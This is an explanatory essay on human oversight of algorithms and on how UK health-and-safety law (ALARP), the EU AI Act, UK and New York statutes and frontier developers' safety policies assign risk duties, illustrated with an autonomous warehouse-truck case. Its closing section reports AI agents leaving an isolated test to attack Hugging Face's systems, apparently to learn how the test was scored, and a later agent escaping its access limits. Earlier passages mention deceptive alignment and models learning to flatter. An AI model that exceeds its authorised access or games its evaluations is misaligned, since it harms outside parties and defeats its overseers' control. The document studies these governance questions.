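Steps reserved for people can also fail when an organization assigns a person to watch a machine. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would then review the plan.

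Later experiments support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, and some of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other group.

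The design of the checking task also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labeling task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to let wrong suggestions through. In the warehouse, a supervisor who has to fill in a form every time they stop a truck will probably stop fewer trucks. The study also found that participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

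*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both. Pickers know things about wet jackets, blocked sightlines and shortcuts that a policy does not learn in simulation, and the employer should ask them about those. But few people can watch thirty trucks on a screen for eight hours and spot the one that is about to make a mistake.

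This evidence undermines oversight in which a person approves a machine's decisions as they come. That is mostly a problem for moment-to-moment choices, and it strengthens the case for handling those through training and guarding them with scanners instead of supervisors. The evidence is less relevant to setting a disproportion factor or deciding on barriers, which people can do without time pressure or a machine's recommendation in front of them. Time is not enough by itself, though, since the people involved in the Nimrod case had four years and still failed.

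### Making the reserved steps real

The employer could start by naming a manager who has the authority to stop the trucks and the budget to change the building. If the manager has to ask head office for £40,000 and expects a refusal, head office is deciding about the barriers and should sign the decision.

The record of that decision should be short enough to read. Its first page could list every open hazard, who has accepted it and why, and the trucks would not start until each hazard had a name against it. Pickers should help write the list. Haddon-Cave drew on advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should point out where more work is needed. Under that approach, identifying an open hazard is useful, so nobody has a reason to hide one.

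Where the employer still relies on a person to catch errors, it should measure how many they catch. It could stage twenty faults over a few months, in a closed aisle and without warning the operator. If the operator caught eighteen, that would give some support to Chambers's assumption that the operator fails one time in ten. If the operator caught only twelve, the failure rate would be four in ten. In his scenario, where one operator controls both the remote override and the stop button, the expected rate of collisions would be four times the target, and the employer would need another safeguard that didn't depend on the operator.

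The employer also needs fixed occasions for reopening the decision. Chambers doubts that periodic reviews, or even reviews after a trigger, will catch every risk that changes over time, so he wants continuous monitoring as well. The named manager should reconsider the decision after a supplier's warning, a retrained policy, a new rack layout or a rise in near misses. Somebody should check that the manager did reconsider it, for instance by asking which measures they rejected and what those would have cost.

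The steps reserved for people take staff time, which the employer should count as part of the cost of running autonomous trucks. Spayne and colleagues report that autonomous systems often become far more expensive than the human alternative once an organization has paid to assure them. If the employer can't spare anyone for these steps, it can still use trucks with drivers.

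## How AI laws and company policies place comparable duties on organizations

HSE applies the 1974 Act to AI at work because the Act sets general goals. Legislators have since written laws about particular kinds of AI, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own policies. Like the 1974 Act, these laws and policies place duties on organizations. They differ in how far an organization has to reduce a risk, and in whether anyone outside it can make it explain why it didn't reduce the risk further.

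| Rules | Who owes the duty | How far the risk must fall | Who has to show it | Date that counts | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Employers, suppliers and some self-employed people | So far as is reasonably practicable | The accused, once the prosecution has proved a risk | The date of the alleged breach | Conviction, including of directors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | As far as technically feasible through design, and to an acceptable level | The provider documents its work and shows conformity | Before sale, then throughout the system's life | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
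| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company authorized to answer for the vehicle | To the level of careful and competent human drivers, or better | The company, to get authorization | At authorization, then while vehicles are in use | Fines and loss of authorization; hiding safety information is a crime |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As far as the developer's own published framework promises | The state, if it sues | The date of the alleged breach | Civil penalties |
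| Developers' own policies | The company that wrote the policy | As far as the policy promises | The company, mostly to itself | Before decisions on training or release | None, unless a law enforces the policy |

### "As far as possible" in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. These include systems that can affect people's access to jobs, education or public services. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act called for providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost.

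Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) call that standard unworkable in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. Their evidence comes from EU medical device law, which already used the same phrase. The international standard for managing device risks had treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. After the Commission objected in 2010, the European edition of the standard did not let manufacturers take economic considerations into account. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

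People also complain that ALARP doesn't tell them where to stop, since HSE has no formula for it either. The separate documents are a more serious problem. An employer on trial under the 1974 Act wants to show the jury what each rejected measure would have cost, because that is its defense. A manufacturer that is not allowed to consider cost has a reason to hide the same figures, which would prevent anyone outside the company from checking them.

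Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI companies to stop reducing risk once they reached the "state of the art", which might mean whatever the largest companies were doing. They noted Google's January 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. They thought Google's motive was purely commercial, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would have let providers weigh a measure's cost and its effect on the system's usefulness. For example, turning an electrosurgical device down until it no longer works makes it less dangerous, but patients lose the treatment. They acknowledged a strong objection, which is that engineers at the provider would be making value judgments about other people's rights, and their employer would profit from a lenient answer. They replied that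 the test should give safety extra weight, and that regulators and the people affected should have a say. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise, partly because the weight it gives to safety can grow with the risk.

The negotiators did not adopt ALARP. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk is judged acceptable. The phrase "technically feasible" came from Parliament, which also wanted the judgment to be reasonable and to involve outside experts and stakeholders when relevant. The final article includes neither requirement. It uses reasonableness only to limit which risks providers must address. These are known or reasonably foreseeable risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

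Suppose the truck supplier sells its system in the EU and it counts as high-risk. A better sensor would halve the risk of a fatal accident, a benefit worth £6,250 over ten years in the earlier barrier calculation, but it would cost £500,000. Because the cost is 80 times the benefit, the supplier could refuse the sensor under ALARP. Article 9, read literally, would require it because it is technically feasible. The supplier could reply that nobody can "reasonably" reduce a risk at that price. Lawyers disagree about how much cost matters under the final wording, and some read it as an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would be weaker than ALARP.

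Read literally, Article 9 has the closest thing in the new rules to a duty to keep reducing risk that is already below a threshold. A provider whose system has an acceptable risk would still have to make any feasible design change that reduced it further. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, and the budget *d* could be one of these. But they must also judge the remaining risk and regularly review the whole process using data collected while the system is in use.

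However, Article 9 covers only what the provider can do through design, development and information. The supplier could recommend the warehouse barriers in its instructions, but the employer would still decide whether to buy them.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their initial date as 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Once the rules are in force, a provider that breaches its obligations will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the penalties article.

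The fines fall on the company. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, note that the AI Act does not directly regulate company boards, but argue that its requirements for oversight and traceable decisions weaken the case for courts to defer to directors. By contrast, a director's neglect can be a crime under section 37 of the 1974 Act.

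The EU separately requires companies with the most advanced AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that describes how they will comply.

### Self-driving vehicles on British roads

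Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives from the driver to a company called the "authorised self-driving entity". The government must authorize a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle behaves, and the regulator pursues the company if the vehicle runs a red light.

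The government has to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. This standard is easier to explain to the public than a disproportion factor, but a company can meet it without making further safety improvements, even if they would cost little.

Suppose a company has 1,000 self-driving vans that each cover 20,000 miles a year, and that they kill one person per 400 million miles, half the rate of careful human drivers. The fleet would cause 0.05 expected deaths a year. A £100 sensor for each van would halve that for five years. It would avoid 0.125 deaths, worth £250,000 at £2m each, for a total cost of £100,000. ALARP would plainly require the sensor. The comparison with human drivers would not, unless the government's principles asked for more. (An employer whose staff travel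 in the vans would still owe its duties under the 1974 Act.)

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that in other fields the law does the opposite, leaving AI developers far too free to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator, and responsibility placed on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its inquiry was about harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, not injuries at work, but the warehouse employer, which has to answer for a policy it can't inspect, is in much the same position as those organizations.

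### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have both passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. When the governor signed it, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

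The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and relies on disclosure. It lets the state hold a developer to its own published promises, which is useful because a company can otherwise abandon a voluntary policy without penalty. But a developer can limit its obligations by promising little, and this approach does not require a company that has kept its promises to look for further measures.

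### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The first frontier safety policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, relied on capability thresholds. A company lists dangerous things a model might become able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and names the safeguards it will add before a model can do them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In its example, a company that releases a model accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires such a weapon.

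Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because these refer directly to harm. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and weapons in the same unit, and so spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" also identifies serious problems with fixed limits on risk. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, particularly for a general-purpose technology with so many possible uses, and a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty. The paper concludes that, for now, companies should base decisions mostly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Whether a company applies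 a risk threshold directly or uses it to set capability thresholds, it should inform the decision without determining it. The paper also argues that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues' advice that a threshold should only inform a decision is sensible, and it is a reason not to treat a budget like *d* as the decision. In the simplest scheme they describe, a company whose estimated risk is over its limit adds whatever safeguards it likes until the estimate falls below the limit, then goes ahead. It stops there for the same reason a constrained policy does. They also describe a scheme with two limits, like HSE's triangle, in which a company below the upper limit would still have to reduce risk to ALARP until it reached the lower one. They report criticisms that ALARP is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation, but the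 criticism of vagueness also applies to their own advice, since someone must still exercise judgment when a threshold only informs a decision.

The developers' policies have not moved in that direction. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

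One argument for this change is consistent with ALARP. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and HSE expects duty holders to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people. But HSE would expect evidence of that transfer and would ask about all the measures short of a pause. Competition alone would be a weak justification, because neither a firm's finances nor common practice in its industry lowers the standard.

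A company policy is a weaker source of duties than any of the laws, because the company can rewrite its own policy. Unlike section 40, which places the burden of proof on an employer, none of the policies places it on the company.

### Safety cases and the risk owner

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure, which would require a safety case, a convincing argument that continuing is safe, before a training run could continue. Under a capability threshold, work continues until a test shows that the model has become dangerous. OpenAI's proposal resembles the rules for some dangerous industries in Britain, which need HSE's consent before they start.

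In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give reasons to be careful about what goes into such a document. They compare the way AI researchers write safety cases with the practice in aviation, nuclear power and defense, and find that the AI versions concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model, fails to find dangerous behavior and concludes that it can deploy the model. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design as well as successful test flights.

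They want a safety case to run from the start of development until the system is retired. It would record early choices, such as which data to leave out of training, as well as testing before release and monitoring afterwards. They also outline a safety case for the claim that a frontier model will not cause a catastrophe. The outline covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only while it is being tested. For each, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

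OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism because it moves the safety argument earlier, into training. Feakins and colleagues would still object if the training case were separate from the release case, because choices made in training affect what can go wrong later. They also warn against "paper safety", where the document exists only to confirm a decision already made. The Nimrod's safety case failed in this way.

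Their comparison with aircraft has a weakness. Engineers can often predict how a wing will behave from its design, but, as Bloomfield and Rushby argued, nobody can yet do that for a trained network. A record of careful decisions during training is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in aviation, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. This seems a good reason to keep both kinds of evidence.

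Feakins and colleagues also want a named "risk owner" or duty holder, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In their worked example, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from training data too large to clean completely. The developer first trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and then trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept that training on ratings has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

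A safety case modelled on HSE's would assess flattery and weapons as separate hazards. It would also have to state how much weapons risk remained and which further measures the developer had rejected. Naming an owner makes it clear whom to ask, but the owner's signature doesn't settle whether the answer is good enough. In British law, an inspector and then a court decide that.

### ALARP when the harm has no limit

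Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP to address a problem with risk assessments that multiply probability by severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite, so the calculated risk is infinite too. They think ALARP eases this problem because its test of gross disproportion lets a risk owner stop reducing the risk at some point and deploy the system.

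If the harm is treated as infinitely bad, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has infinite benefit. No finite cost can then be disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt every such measure, including not deploying the model.

A developer could avoid this by giving the harm a finite value. Eight billion deaths at £2m each come to £16,000 trillion, leaving out future generations. With a factor of 10, the most the developer would have to spend depends on how far the measure lowers the chance of catastrophe:

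| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Value of the benefit | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| One in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |

A developer that refused a £1 billion safeguard would therefore be right if one row applied and badly wrong if the other did, and nobody can currently tell which does. Koessler and colleagues' doubts about risk estimates matter most here, because the reasoning depends on a tiny probability that no one can measure.

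HSE's own framework also limits individual risk, as well as weighing costs. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be ten times HSE's upper limit for the public, and HSE would normally rule out the activity before comparing any costs. But if the chance were 1 in 10 million a year, each person's risk would be in the broadly acceptable region, even though the expected number of deaths would be 800 a year. HSE designed the triangle and its individual risk figures for places like factories and power stations, not for an accident that kills everyone, and it needed a separate criterion even for accidents that kill fifty people.

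ALARP could still be useful to a frontier developer as a procedure, because the developer can list possible measures and justify each one it rejects without putting a price on human extinction. But someone must first set a level of risk above which the developer may not proceed. It is hard to see how one company's risk owner could accept a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf. Koessler and colleagues would give regulators a leading role in deciding such questions, as would Fraser and Bello y Villarino.

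### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report in August, and so did METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI risks. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

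OpenAI could try to prevent a repeat by changing what it rewards. An agent can learn to stay within the scope of its task, just as a truck can learn to slow down near people. Most of the measures that OpenAI took or announced over the following weeks were of another sort:

| Measure | Could a model's objective have contained it? |
|---|---|
| Pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No, because a model in training does not decide whether its training continues |
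| Holding back the largest planned training run until 28 August | No, because the model did not exist yet |
| Stopping internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever the work fell short of stricter controls | No, because this governs the company's staff and computers |
| Limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers | No, because the company chooses who gets access |
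| Having the public version of Astra refuse advanced hacking requests | Yes, at least in part, because refusing is something a model can do |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's pauses, which delayed work on its most valuable products and which only people with authority over the whole company could have ordered. The pauses were like taking the warehouse trucks out of service, which no driving policy can do. No objective could supply the independent reports either, since their value comes from the investigators not being the developer or its models.

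Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in a training run again got past the limits on its access to the outside world. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that by the end of the month the company had also shelved the release of a newer model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

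The 1974 Act would not have covered these events, which involved an American company and damage to computer systems rather than a danger to anyone's health, but its test is still useful for examining them. After July, OpenAI knew that its agents could break out of a test. In August it could have ordered the wider pause that it ordered in September, but it chose a narrower one. Under an ALARP duty, it would have to show that the wider pause would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk at that time. It may have had good reasons, because stopping nearly everything is very expensive and the stricter controls might have been enough. The European Commission could perhaps ask for those reasons under its rules on advanced models, but New York's law had not yet taken effect, and OpenAI's own policy could not compel it to give them to anyone.
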